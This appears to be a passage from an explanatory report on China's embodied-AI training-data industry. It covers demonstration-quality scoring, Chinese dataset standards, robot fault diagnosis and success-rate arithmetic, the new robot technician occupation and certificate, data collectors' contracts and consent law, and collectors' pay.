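$H(A)$ is high when the dataset contains many different actions. $H(A\mid S)$ is high when the action is hard to predict even when the situation is known. A good demonstration therefore adds variety to the dataset while remaining predictable from what the robot senses. If a trainer sometimes pauses above the cup and sometimes grabs it at once, for no visible reason, $H(A\mid S)$ goes up and the score goes down.

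The scores agreed fairly well with experts' ratings of the demonstrations. Training only on the higher-scoring demonstrations improved performance on robomimic by 5 to 10 percent, and it also helped on real robot arms. The method needs no robot tests, but it can't measure whether a demonstration leads to success. It might also give a low score to a recovery from a dropped cup, because few other recordings show what to do in that situation.

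Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) started from the robot's results instead. In *CUPID*, they ran a trained policy, noted which attempts succeeded, and estimated how each demonstration had affected the outcome. Deleting one demonstration and retraining would answer this directly, but doing it thousands of times would take far too long. An influence function gives an approximate answer without retraining:

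$$\text{influence of demonstration } i\approx-\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected score on the task, and $\ell_i$ is its loss on demonstration $i$. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the policy's numbers $\theta$ that increases a quantity fastest, and $H_\theta$ describes how the training loss curves around the current $\theta$. The result is positive when giving the demonstration slightly more weight in training would raise the expected score. If it is negative, the demonstration is probably hurting the policy's performance.

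Policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen this way, matched the best results on robomimic. The method also picked out demonstrations that had taught the robot to rely on a misleading cue in the scene. But to use the method, a developer first needs a trained policy and a batch of scored tests. The ranking depends on those tests, so a demonstration ranked as useless after tests in a bright laboratory might still help in a dim warehouse.

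Both methods compare a recording with the rest of the dataset or with the robot's later performance, neither of which the trainer can see. So neither method gives a company a good reason to reject a trainer's work on the day it arrives.

### The standard on dataset quality

China now has an industry standard for this kind of data, YD/T 6771—2026, whose title covers quality requirements and evaluation methods for embodied AI datasets. 界面新闻's *AI行业标准落地，南方基金钟贇聚焦产业成长机遇* (2026), a piece promoting an investment fund, reported in August that the industry ministry had approved the standard and CAICT had led the drafting. More than 40 organisations took part. The standard took effect on 1 November 2026, as planned, according to the DoNews column and *具身智能标准落地 数据质量成新胜负手* (2026) from the financial site 中财网.

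According to these accounts, the standard is meant to move the industry from collecting more data to collecting better data. They don't give its pass marks, such as the longest permitted delay between camera and arm or the lowest acceptable share of correct labels, so it is hard to judge how strict the standard is. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so a data company can ignore it unless a customer's contract requires it.

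Other rules arrived at about the same time, and they are easy to mix up:

| Document | Subject | In force |
|---|---|---|
| YD/T 6770—2026 | How to test embodied AI, in simulation and on real robots | 1 June 2026 |
| GB/Z 218.1-2026 | National guidance on the quality of data recorded in the real world | On publication, reported in September 2026 |
| YD/T 6771—2026 | Quality of embodied AI datasets and how to evaluate it | 1 November 2026 |
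| One of five humanoid robot standards | Managing training data, from collection and labelling to exchange and deletion | On publication, reported in November 2026 |

According to *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026), the testing standard sets out how to arrange the environment, build the task list, run the tests and calculate the results. The Zhejiang Institute of Quality Sciences, one of the drafting bodies, described the national guidance as a basis for collecting, processing, managing and using real-world data (*标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布*, 2026). The humanoid robot standards appear in 中财网's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026).

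In August, when the ministry had approved the dataset standard but it was not yet in force, CAICT reported that the industry still lacked a common system for evaluating quality. Each site decided for itself whether to keep failed attempts and how to mark abnormal data. The standard may change that, but the work is evidently unfinished, because on 10 November a national committee set up another working group to look for gaps in the standards for embodied AI data.

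According to the DoNews column, no data standard is likely to make recordings fully interchangeable while robots have such different bodies. Its example is a Beijing centre that bought more than 120 robots from over ten brands to meet different companies' requirements. A common file format would make those recordings easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove physical differences between robots, such as having two fingers instead of five.

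### Finding the cause of a failure

At the Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Ningbo, Jiang Zebin works on the stage after training, mainly for industrial tasks such as handling flexible tubes, sorting parts and plugging in connectors. In *具身智能机器人应用技术员* (窦, 2026), a profile from the overseas edition of People's Daily, he says that a grasp lasting a few seconds often requires several hundred recordings, which his team must then clean and label.

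He prepares data and starts training a model in the morning, reads new research papers in the afternoon, and tests the trained model on a real robot in the early evening.

When the robot makes a mistake, Jiang opens its recognition log and checks the possible causes. The vision software may have misjudged the object, the robot may have planned a poor path, or the training data may have been insufficient or low-quality.

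Suppose the robot closes its gripper beside a container. If the log places the container 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the vision software is at fault, and Jiang might check the camera's calibration. If the log has the right position but the arm swings into the shelf, the planned path is the problem. If the robot manages the task under the usual lamp but fails when someone dims it, the training data probably contains too few dark scenes. The last two faults can look the same from a distance.

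It helps to change only one thing at a time. Jiang could put the container back in its familiar place, leave the light dim, and see whether the robot succeeds. CAICT's report describes training grounds that do this systematically, changing the objects, positions, lighting and instructions, or having people get in the way. Staff there can repeat a failure much more often, and more safely, than they could on a customer's production line.

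A correct diagnosis can save days of work. Changing a setting might take minutes, but making several hundred new recordings would take more than an afternoon, even for Zhengzheng, the Beijing operator who finishes 200 simple ones in that time. Some policies turn pictures directly into movements, which makes diagnosis harder. A technician can't look up a separate estimate of the container's position, so they have to infer the cause from which changes make the robot fail.

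Jiang's team does most of its training at the centre but also records in factories, so that the data includes cluttered backgrounds and bad light.

### What a 97 percent success rate means

One of the robots Jiang helped train, the NAVIAI WA2, has two arms on a wheeled base and moves containers for a large logistics company. 窦 reports that it picks up and puts down containers of the same type with a success rate of 99 percent, and 97 percent overall. Those are high figures for a single movement, but a warehouse robot has to repeat it all day. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is

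$$P(n\text{ in a row})=p^{\,n}$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

At 97 percent, then, about one run of ten in every four contains at least one failure.

Real failures are rarely independent. If a robot works perfectly on nine days out of ten, but succeeds only 70 percent of the time on the tenth because low sunlight dazzles its camera, its average is still 97 percent. Its chance of ten successes in a row on a randomly chosen day is about 90 percent, compared with 74 percent if failures were independent. Since sunlight causes all the failures, the technician would do better to fit a blind than to collect more data.

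Recovering from misses helps even more. If the robot notices each miss and tries once more with the same chance of success, it completes 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 99.91 percent of the movements, and its chance of completing ten in a row is about 99 percent. This assumes that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

The WA2 also ran for three days without a fault at a logistics fair in Stuttgart in March. If each movement had a 97 percent chance of success and the robot couldn't retry, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing even 100 movements without a miss. So "fault" probably meant a breakdown rather than a missed grasp, or else the robot had an easier job or could retry.

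A small test can give a misleading success rate. A robot with a true success rate of 97 percent will score 99 or better out of 100 about one time in five by luck. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 99 percent, a tester needs around 300 attempts without a failure, since a robot at exactly 99 percent would manage that only 5 percent of the time. The profile of Jiang doesn't give the number of attempts behind the WA2's rates, so the gap between 97 and 99 percent may be less exact than it looks.

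### Deciding when the robot should stop

Tang Zixiang's robots in Chongqing replace or assist human inspectors in dangerous places and, Xinhua reported, have to run reliably for long periods. The requirements he and other technicians set for speed, recovery and stopping therefore matter more there than in a warehouse.

A planning form on the Beijing government's website, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, has a sample entry listing such requirements for a robot that plugs test leads carrying several hundred volts into battery packs, a job in which workers risk electric arcs. The robot must recognise the parts with at least 98 percent accuracy, position the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree, finish each cycle within 15 seconds, and succeed at least 99 percent of the time.

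At 15 seconds a cycle, the robot makes 240 attempts an hour. A 99 percent success rate means about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, and 97 percent would mean about 58. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, that adds up to roughly 40 minutes of work per shift at 99 percent and nearly two hours at 97 percent.

The sample requirements also don't quite fit together, because they call for a 99 percent success rate but allow the robot to misidentify 2 percent of the parts. If it fails whenever it misidentifies a part, it can succeed in at most 98 percent of attempts. Either the robot must be able to look again, or the 99 percent counts only attempts in which it recognised the parts correctly. A technician would need to settle which applies before starting the test.

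The robot has 15 seconds to insert the plug, including any time it spends recovering from a failed attempt. A robot that takes 12 seconds per attempt has no time for a second one, while a robot that takes seven does. But moving the arm faster may make it less accurate and cause more failed attempts.

To test recovery, testers have to cause failures on purpose. Tang, who already varies the knobs his robots practise on, could also start a robot with its gripper half off a knob, or move the knob while the robot is reaching for it. If a robot always starts from a tidy position, it might pass hundreds of tests without anyone finding out what it does after a slip.

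The rule for stopping depends on what another attempt could damage. Dropping an empty container wastes a few seconds, so a warehouse robot can usually try again. A robot with a high-voltage plug stuck halfway in a socket should probably stop pushing once the force passes a set limit, and call someone. Stopping can also be unsafe if the robot blocks an emergency exit or leaves a valve half open, so a technician also has to decide where the robot should go and what it should let go of.

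Calling a person works only if somebody is available. During the October holiday, a museum guide robot that Jiang had trained worked without a dedicated operator beside it while staff monitored it remotely. This arrangement is sensible for a robot that gives tours, but at a chemical plant, the person who answers the call may have to put on protective clothing and walk to the robot.

Each time a person takes over, the robot can record what went wrong and how the person fixed it. In its report, CAICT rates data from working robots as the most expensive kind but among the most useful, because it contains rare failures that nobody thought to stage. In one project by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and AgiBot, researchers continually fed such data back into training. On long tasks, the average score for individual steps was nearly 50 percent higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations.

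## Getting the job: qualifications, contracts and consent

Technicians like Tang and Jiang usually have an engineering degree, while many data collectors start after a short class or with no training. Official recognition matters mainly to technicians. Collectors have more reason to worry about their contracts, which affect who pays if they get hurt and where videos of their homes or workplaces may end up.

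### The official definition

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security proposed the new occupation around the start of July 2026. According to 谢 (2026), in *12个新职业向社会公示 包括具身智能机器人应用技术员等*, its notice listed 12 occupations and gave the public until 17 July to comment. The ministry defined an embodied intelligence robot application technician as a person who uses teleoperation equipment, tools for digitising physical spaces and simulation test platforms to do the following work:

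- collect and process data from a robot's interactions, recorded by several kinds of sensor
- fine-tune AI models and adapt them to the robot
- install and debug hardware and software on site
- monitor how well the robot runs, and maintain and improve it

On 9 September the ministry and other departments adopted 11 new occupations, including this one, and 23 new specialties within existing occupations. That brought the number of new occupations since 2019 to 121, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). The definition in 窦's November profile of Jiang is almost identical to the one in the July notice.

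Tan Ning, who steers a gripper towards a water bottle in Qingdao, clearly does the first kind of work on the list. Wang Xiaohua, who wears a headband to film her housework in Jilin, also collects data but uses none of the listed tools. The definition doesn't specify how many of the four kinds of work a person must do, so it is unclear whether someone who only records demonstrations belongs to the occupation.

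### What recognition changes

The ministry now has to write a national standard for the occupation, which colleges and examiners can use to decide what to teach and test. 吴 (2026), in *反映新技术发展方向 具身智能机器人应用技术员等11个新职业正式发布*, reported that the ministry planned to speed up this work. Experts quoted in Economic Information Daily's *新职业“上新”折射产业发展新风向* (2026) said new occupations still needed skill standards and rules for training and assessment. In late November, 窦 found that technicians still had no established training route. Jiang's generation had studied robotics but taught themselves the job's practical skills.

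Recognition can also bring public money. People in a listed occupation become eligible for related national policies and support, according to Xinhua's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026). *这批新职业，非常缺人！* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions a national campaign that subsidises more than 10 million training enrolments a year in fields including AI.

An applicant can't tell from that figure whether a particular course qualifies, because cities keep their own lists. Shanghai's list, *上海市职业技能提升补贴目录* (Shanghai human resources bureau, 2026), included the "AI trainer", an older occupation that involves preparing data for AI systems. But the bureau issued it in January, eight months before the ministry adopted the robot occupation, so an applicant in Shanghai should check for an update before paying. In Zhejiang province, the labour department and the trade union federation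 decided to run model courses for people already working in the field.

Recognition doesn't set a wage, turn a day labourer into an employee, or require people to have a licence before they train robots.

### A certificate from another ministry

The first official certificate for the job appeared on 26 August 2026, two weeks before the labour ministry adopted the occupation. It comes from the Education and Examination Centre of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which developed it with Leju Robotics, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen. It is separate from the national standard that the labour ministry has promised, although the two have nearly the same name.

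The fullest account is in Longhua News's *龙华企业乐聚机器人参与牵头制定，全国首个人形机器人技术员考级标准发布* (2026), from a local news site in Shenzhen. Candidates take a theory exam and a practical exam, each marked out of 100, and must pass both. There are three levels:

| Level | What the holder should be able to do alone | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Basic debugging, remote control of a robot, recording and labelling data, setting parameters | Students in related subjects at secondary vocational school or above; people with equivalent education or a year of related work |
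| Intermediate | Diagnosing faults, complex operation, managing data, installing software on or near the robot | Holders of the junior certificate with two years' experience; students in related subjects at higher vocational college or above; technicians with equivalent education |
| Senior | Maintaining the whole system, complex mapping between operator and robot, processing data from several kinds of sensor, installing and improving AI models | Holders of the intermediate certificate with three years' experience; university students in related subjects; technicians with equivalent education |

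Someone who starts with the junior certificate needs at least five years of work before taking the senior exam. A university student in a related subject can take the senior exam straight away, so passing it doesn't prove that someone has worked with robots in a factory. The practical exam may make up for this if it is hard enough.

Most of Tan's work falls within the junior level. 柳 describes the certificate as a standard measure of skills that trainers previously found hard to explain to employers. That would be useful to someone like Tan, whose degree is in education. But 柳's main source on the certificate's importance is a director at Leju, which has an interest in the certificate's success.

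The first official test centre opened on 20 September at a robot data training centre in Foshan, with Leju's participation, and the first class began the same day. On 31 October, Leju and two educational institutions launched an alliance of more than 500 members from 29 provinces. Longhua News's *机器人员工多了 “带岗员”也得跟上* (2026) reported that the alliance has identified 20 typical jobs and is linking courses to the certificate. Leju will provide training platforms and recommend selected students to companies for internships and jobs.

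The certificate could help a student get a first job, especially at a company that uses Leju's robots. Other employers may care less about it, and an applicant can ask them before paying for the exam.

### Engineering degrees and neighbourhood classes

Jiang has a robotics-related degree from the Technical University of Munich and interned at Huawei and BMW before returning to China in late 2023. He told 窦 that the job requires basic coding and a willingness to work with real machines. A technician has to install robots, calibrate sensors, understand basic electronics and find faults. The most senior people usually have degrees in subjects such as computer science, automation or control engineering.

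In May, 央视财经 reported that the education ministry had backed nine universities in adding undergraduate majors in embodied AI. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030.

Engineers can also gain professional titles, which are different from the technician certificate. Beijing's rules, *北京市机器人专业职称评价试行办法*, cover people who design robot parts, write algorithms, build whole robots or integrate them into workplaces. The titles run from assistant engineer to the highest grade of senior engineer. Staff of private companies can apply.

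Collectors can start with far less. In Tai'an, Shandong province, the data company Shandong Shucaigu and the local labour department run classes for ordinary residents. According to CCTV's *做家务就能挣钱？* (2026), they have held several rounds in more than ten neighbourhoods since June. Residents learn how to operate the camera and what to watch for when filming.

The company opened in April in Bocheng, a resettlement community of more than 5,000 households from eight villages. It wanted real homes to film in and many people to do the filming. The labour department advertised the work through its local job centres and organised visits.

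Chen Junxi, 46, became a home collector after taking the course. He looks after his elderly mother and can't leave to work elsewhere, so he puts on the camera in the morning and films himself washing vegetables, cooking and tidying up. He has since recommended the job to several relatives. Qiu Wenjing, 32, started at home and now also films in a supermarket, where she arranges fruit and stocks shelves after taking her child to school. In a nearby village, people who make tofu, steamed buns and pancakes wear the cameras while they work.

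By September more than 200 people in the district were recording. A class like this removes most of the barriers for someone who can't travel or has no degree. But Chen would need much more study to move into a job like Jiang's.

### Who the employer is

People who do the same recording work can have very different contracts. At Jiang's centre in Zhejiang, 184 technicians are regular staff, and interns bring the total to more than 200. Beijing Daily found that staffing companies had hired some collectors directly, while others got work through intermediaries. Wang accepts her tasks on an online platform. An embodied AI data company that 易's colleagues visited relies mainly on outsourced collectors.

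Chinese law gives these groups different protection:

| Arrangement | Social insurance | Injury at work | Unpaid wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Employer and worker contribute to pension, medical and unemployment insurance | Work-injury insurance, paid for by the employer | Complaint to labour inspectors, or free arbitration |
| Agency worker employed by a dispatch agency | Same as for an employee, through the agency | Work-injury insurance through the agency | Claim against the agency, and sometimes also the company where the person works |
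| Student intern | Usually none through the internship | Usually liability insurance arranged by the school or company | Claim under the internship agreement, with help from the school |
| Independent platform worker | Usually arranges their own | Private accident insurance, if any; otherwise a claim that the company was at fault | Claim in a civil court |

Suppose a collector cuts a finger while chopping vegetables on camera. If she is an employee, work-injury insurance can cover her even if nobody else was at fault. Under the Social Insurance Law, her employer must pay the premiums, and if the employer failed to insure her, it must pay the benefits itself. An independent platform worker would generally have to show that the company was at fault, perhaps because its instructions made her watch the camera instead of the knife.

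Even employees have a harder time claiming for strain that builds up gradually. China's list of occupational diseases has included carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, since August 2025, but only for manufacturing workers who do repetitive or forceful wrist work. Someone like Tan, whose hand goes numb from gripping a controller, might struggle to show that she qualifies.

Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer must give an employee a written contract within a month of the employee starting work. After that, an employer who hasn't provided one owes double wages for up to 11 months. The employer must also register the employee for social insurance within 30 days. According to a 2025 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an agreement to go without social insurance is invalid even if the worker signed it.

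Part-time employees have fewer rights. They may work an average of up to four hours a day and 24 hours a week for one employer. The employer doesn't have to give them a written contract, but must insure them against injury and pay them at least every 15 days. Wang is paid at the end of the month, which would be too late for a part-time employee, but she probably isn't one because she is 62 and works through a platform.

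"Agency work" can also be misleading, because the agency may not be the worker's employer. A licensed dispatch agency employs workers, must offer them a contract of at least two years and may not charge them a fee, but an intermediary may simply introduce people to a job. Xiaopan, who told Beijing Daily that an intermediary found her a recording job with daily pay, almost certainly didn't have a two-year dispatch contract. Insurance fees came out of her pay. Employees don't pay for work-injury insurance, so the money may have gone towards a private accident policy, which can cover much less.

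Student interns generally aren't employees. Under rules that eight government bodies issued in 2021, a vocational student on a work placement needs an agreement signed by the school, the company and the student. The company must pay the student directly, and the school may not use an intermediary to organise the placement. A student who can do the job fairly independently should in principle receive at least 80 percent of the normal wage for it, or the lowest wage grade. These protections wouldn't cover Sun's summer job if he found it himself. Labour ministry guidance from 1995 does not treat students' spare-time work as employment.

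### When the contract has the wrong name

A company can still be a worker's legal employer even if it calls the contract a service agreement. Under guidance from 2005, officials look at whether the company manages the worker, whether its rules apply to them and whether the work is part of its business. In guiding cases published in December 2024, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to examine how much control a platform actually has over a person's work.

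It is hard to say whether people who record at home are employees. The company dictates how to hold the head, which tasks count and which recordings fail, but the collector can often choose when to work. One mother of two told Beijing Daily that she records for about six hours each weekday. She has a fairly strong argument that she is an employee if the company requires those hours and punishes absences, but a much weaker one if she can stop for a week without asking.

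In 2021 the labour ministry and seven other bodies recognised a middle group of platform workers, whom a company manages to some extent but does not fully employ. Companies should give them written agreements and pay them at least the local minimum wage. A separate injury scheme, which began in 2022, initially covered drivers and couriers but not people who film housework.

Equipment charges are another sign of how a company classifies its workers. According to 易, Mifeng's crowdsourcing platform rented out cameras for 19 yuan a day during a promotion, with a minimum of one week. The Labour Contract Law bars employers from demanding a deposit or other property from people they hire. The platform can charge rent more easily if its collectors are independent, but independent collectors lose most of the protection employees have.

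Subcontracting makes it harder to recover unpaid wages. 易 found that an order may pass through several companies before it reaches the person wearing the camera. Under the 2025 court interpretation, workers can claim wages and injury benefits from a company that passed the work to a subcontractor with no legal right to operate. But if every subcontractor is properly registered, workers may have to claim against the small firm that hired them, even if a much larger company receives the recordings.

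### The sewing-machine operator's camera

In 易's article, the sewing-machine operator whose factory put cameras on nearly all its workers is called Zhang Li. Managers told the workers they would earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing the camera during their normal shifts. Zhang didn't think much about it. She found the camera tiring after a while but was glad of the money.

According to 易, many of the workers didn't care where the videos went or what anyone used them for. The article doesn't mention a consent form or show that the factory sells the footage. But there is a market for this kind of video, so it matters what the factory would have to do before selling it.

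Under the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021, personal information includes any recorded information about an identifiable person. The factory knows who wears each camera, so the law very probably applies to recordings it keeps under workers' names or device numbers, even if the footage shows only hands.

An employer can handle some personal information without consent, for example when it needs the information to manage staff under properly adopted workplace rules. But the factory can make clothes without putting cameras on workers' foreheads, so it would find it hard to argue that it needs these videos to manage staff. It would probably need Zhang's consent.

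Article 14 of the law requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. Someone would have to tell Zhang who was collecting the video, what it was for and how long they would keep it. The offer "Wear this and earn 10 yuan more" leaves out nearly all of that. If the factory collected the video to check stitching quality and later decided to use it to train robots, it would need to ask for consent again.

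The factory would also need Zhang's separate consent under Article 23 to give the videos to a data company that would use them for its own purposes. It would have to tell her the company's name and contact details, what the company planned to do with the videos and what kinds of information it would receive. A general sentence about "business use" in her employment contract would probably not meet this requirement.

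Whether she can refuse is just as important. Consent may well be voluntary if workers who don't use the camera lose only the extra 10 yuan, but it probably isn't if managers give them worse shifts. The problem would be more serious for people who can't easily leave. Someone at a labour agency told 易's colleagues about an idea to put cameras on people working inside certain "confidential institutions", though nobody has independently confirmed that such a project exists.

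### Relatives, customers and passers-by

Zhang can consent to the use of her own information, but not on behalf of the colleague at the next machine. Similarly, if Chen's mother walks through the kitchen while he films, he needs her consent too. Under Article 1033 of the Civil Code, nobody may film another person's home or private activities without their explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1019 separately protects a person's recognisable image.

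Information about children under 14 is sensitive personal information, so a company needs a parent's or guardian's consent to handle it. The law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, but the exemption probably doesn't cover someone who sends the video to a company for money.

Consent is harder to get in shops because customers come and go, and the owner's permission to film doesn't cover them. In Tai'an, local officials helped the company arrange access to pharmacies as well as supermarkets. A video of somebody buying medicine could reveal an illness, and health information is also sensitive. Filming before opening time or in a closed aisle would avoid most of the problem.

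Article 26 allows cameras to be installed in public places only if they are necessary for public security and marked with a clear sign. The operator needs each person's separate consent to use the images for any other purpose. It is uncertain whether the article covers the recording devices that street cleaners wear for Physen AI, since a worn device may not count as "installed" in a public place. If it does, the company could hardly get consent from every passing electric bike rider the devices record.

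Blurring faces afterwards reduces the risk, but the original recording still needs a justification because it captured people's faces. A voice, a tattoo or an address on a parcel may also identify someone whose face is blurred.

### What the law leaves open

A factory could argue that it needs no further consent to collect Zhang's video because she made a separate contract to supply it for 10 yuan an hour. The Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to handle information that is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. The courts would have to decide whether this applies when the employer wrote the contract and the worker may not know what the video is for.

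It is also unclear when a video of hands stops being personal information. The law doesn't apply to anonymised information, but information is anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it or reverse the process. Removing Zhang's name from a file may not be enough if the data company keeps a list that links the camera's number to her.

People have the right to withdraw consent, though this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If Zhang withdrew hers, the data company should delete her videos or, if deletion is technically too difficult, stop using them except to store and protect them. If developers have already used the recordings to train a policy, the law has no specific rule on whether they must retrain it, and removing one worker's influence from its billions of adjustable numbers would be difficult.

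Consent also doesn't give Zhang a share of what buyers pay. Privacy law gives her some control over information about her, but it doesn't clearly make her the owner of the way she lines up two pieces of cloth. A government policy document from December 2022 called for people who contribute to the value of data to receive a fair return, but she would still need a contract term to claim a particular amount.

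### What to ask before accepting

An applicant should first find out the full name of the company that will sign the contract, and whether the same company will pay them. They should also check the contract's title, because the Chinese terms for a labour contract (劳动合同) and a service contract (劳务合同) differ by only one character. The title alone doesn't determine which type of contract it is, but a service contract usually means the company doesn't intend to provide social insurance.

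Applicants may want to ask who pays for an injury and request a copy of any private insurance policy. After the first month, employees can check whether the company has registered them for social insurance. Students should ask their school whether the job is a formal placement, because that affects both their pay and their insurance.

For work paid by the effective hour, the contract should specify who can reject a recording, for what reasons and how soon the collector will find out. Applicants should also ask about rent, deposits and charges for damaged equipment. Screenshots of accepted tasks and uploaded hours may later be a collector's only evidence of how much they worked.

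Before recording anything, a collector should know which companies will receive the video, what they may use it for, how long they will keep it and how to ask for it to be deleted. In a home, everyone who lives there should have a chance to refuse. In a shop or factory, the collector should ask what customers and colleagues have been told, and what happens to anyone who prefers to work without the camera.

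## Pay, quotas and physical strain

Sun, the 22-year-old student from Shanxi, earned 120 yuan (about $18) for an eight-hour day shift, or 15 yuan an hour. His company required at least three effective hours a day, so it paid up to 40 yuan per effective hour. In October, 钛媒体 interviewed a student whose age, province and work match Sun's, and reported that the student worked six days a week and earned 135 yuan for a night shift.

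### What trainers earn

The figures below are all from 2026. Most come from one worker, advert or company, so they are a better guide to the range of pay than to typical pay.

| Paid by | Place and time | Work | Yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | China, October | Various | 4,000–6,000 | Sputnik Србија |
| Month | Shenzhen, August | Mostly head cameras | 6,000–7,000, down from 8,000–10,000 | 虎嗅网 |
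| Month | Chongqing, October | Head camera at home, full-time | About 5,000 with bonuses | 钛媒体 |
| Day | Guangzhou, from spring | Washing dishes, later labelling parcels | 100, later 150 | 钛媒体 |
| Day | Beijing, June | Sensor gloves and helmet camera | 200, or 250 at night | 钛媒体 |
| Day | June, city not given | Teleoperation, 9:00 to 18:30 | 200–250 | 虎嗅网 |
| Hour | July, city not given | Recording through an intermediary | 15 | Beijing Daily |
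| Hour | Shandong | Filming housework | 20 | Rest of World |
| Hour | Several cities | Handheld grippers | About 20, or 200 a day | The Standard |
| Effective hour | September, company's claim | Filming at home and elsewhere | 70 | Beijing Daily |
| Effective hour | October, Mifeng's platform | Filming at home | 20–45 | 易 |

Even if Sun worked 26 day shifts in a month, he would earn 3,120 yuan, which is below the monthly pay range in the October reports.

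Lin Yihan, a recent graduate who had done the job for several months, described the fall in pay in Shenzhen. When the industry was new, companies competed for people who could move accurately and put up with the work. They have since standardised the recording rules, so they depend less on any one collector, and they now pay by the hour or by the recording. Some people still earned more that summer. Kailin, a first-year university student with an internship agreement, got about 350 yuan a day, or around 8,000 a month.

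Some headlines give much higher figures for a different job. 华尔街见闻's *缺人！年薪最高80万元，“机器人教练”成职场新风口* describes "robot coaches" in Ningbo who, according to a local company, earn 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year (roughly 42,000 to 67,000 yuan a month). They are application engineers who get robots working in factories. Demonstrating tasks such as folding towels does not pay that much.

### Why pay varies so much

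Harder work sometimes pays more. Li Zhe, the collector in Guangzhou, started at 100 yuan a day for washing dishes and moving a tea set between tables. His pay rose to 150 when he began labelling parcels, which required a heavy glove and more careful movements. Night shifts also pay more, by 15 yuan at Sun's company and 50 at the site in Beijing.

Intermediaries take a share of the pay. At the Beijing site, the company that needed the recordings said it paid the labour agency 300 yuan per person per day, while the agency offered workers 200 for a day shift. That left the agency with a third of the money, before its own costs. Xiaopan, who earned 15 yuan an hour through an intermediary, took home 147 yuan after one exhausting day. She must have worked almost ten hours, or longer given the insurance deduction. By contrast, Beijing Daily found staffing companies that hired collectors directly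 and paid them 200 to 300 yuan for five to eight hours.

Wu Tongyu, a sociologist at Zhejiang University who has studied data labelling, thinks these chains exist because developers' needs are unpredictable. An engineer may want a little data for one test and then suddenly need a huge amount more. Intermediaries can find workers at short notice, but each one tries to cut costs and pass on the risk. Wu told 中国新闻周刊 (*狂飙750亿的高科技行业，其实靠宝妈*, 2026) that the people at the end of a long chain have the least bargaining power.

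Pay figures are confusing mainly because some are given per effective hour rather than per hour worked. Gao Shaolong, the head of Jiyuan Zhihang, which receives Wang Xiaohua's housework videos, gave the figure of 70 yuan per effective hour. A collector who needs two hours of work to produce one effective hour would earn 35 yuan an hour at that rate. Ms Li, the mother of two who records for about six hours each weekday, told Beijing Daily that she makes a little over 4,000 yuan a month, or about 30 yuan an hour over 22 days. This is compatible with Gao's figure, because if her company also paid 70 yuan per effective hour, she would need only about 2.6 effective hours a day to earn that much.

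Gao blames the differences in pay on a lack of common standards, since companies want different data and collect it in different ways. That probably explains part of the differences, but not the money that intermediaries keep.

Differences in benefits also make pay harder to compare. Xiaoran, a data collector in Chongqing, gets social insurance on top of her monthly pay of about 5,000 yuan, which most people who record for a platform do not.

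### From 45 yuan an hour to 10

When Mifeng celebrated its 20,000th set of recording equipment at the end of August, a demonstrator said its new platform would pay 45 yuan an hour, according to 东方财富网's *时薪45元 “数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (2026). In October, 易 tried the platform and found that the basic rate was 20 yuan per effective hour. A daily bonus added 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour, depending on how many effective hours the collector had produced that day, so 45 yuan was the maximum rate.

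Collectors also rent the camera, for 19 yuan a day during the promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. Their real hourly pay is

$$w=\frac{re-c}{h}$$

where $r$ is the rate per effective hour, $e$ is the number of effective hours, $c$ is the day's rent and $h$ is the number of hours worked. Suppose a collector works for eight hours and produces six effective hours. At the basic rate, she earns 6 × 20 = 120 yuan, and has 101 or 81 yuan left after paying the rent.

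| Rate per effective hour | Rent per day | Left after rent | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan | 19 yuan | 101 yuan | 12.6 yuan |
| 20 yuan | 39 yuan | 81 yuan | 10.1 yuan |
| 45 yuan | 19 yuan | 251 yuan | 31.4 yuan |
| 45 yuan | 39 yuan | 231 yuan | 28.9 yuan |

The last two rows assume that six effective hours are enough for the top bonus and that the bonus applies to all six.

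Six effective hours out of eight is also a good day. A beginner who gets three effective hours from six hours of work earns 60 yuan at the basic rate. After paying 19 or 39 yuan in camera rent, she has 41 or 21 yuan left, which is 6.8 or 3.5 yuan per hour worked. Rent takes a larger share of her pay because she has fewer effective hours. The promotional offer also required a week's rental, so a collector who films on only five days pays 133 yuan for the week, or almost 27 yuan per day of filming. 易's half-hour trial earned less than 10 yuan, which wouldn't have covered one day's rent.

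Other companies lend the equipment but still pay far less than their adverts suggest. The reporter who spent ten days recording with grippers at home had seen the job advertised at 200 yuan a day, but she received less than 1,000 yuan in total. In her article for 钛媒体, she calculated that she had earned under 20 yuan an hour, slightly more than making bubble tea pays. Her project paid just under 1 yuan per effective minute up to a daily minimum of three or four hours, and more than 1 yuan per effective minute after that. To encourage newcomers, a group leader told them about a collector who managed six effective hours a day and made 5,000 to 6,000 yuan in less than half a month. Those earnings are possible at the project's rates, but at the reporter's early pace, six effective hours would have taken at least twelve hours of work.

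### Compared with minimum and average wages

In September 2025, Beijing raised its minimum wage to 2,540 yuan a month for full-time employees and 27.7 yuan an hour for part-time employees. Over a standard month of 174 hours, the full-time minimum works out to 14.6 yuan an hour. The part-time rate is much higher because it includes an allowance for social insurance.

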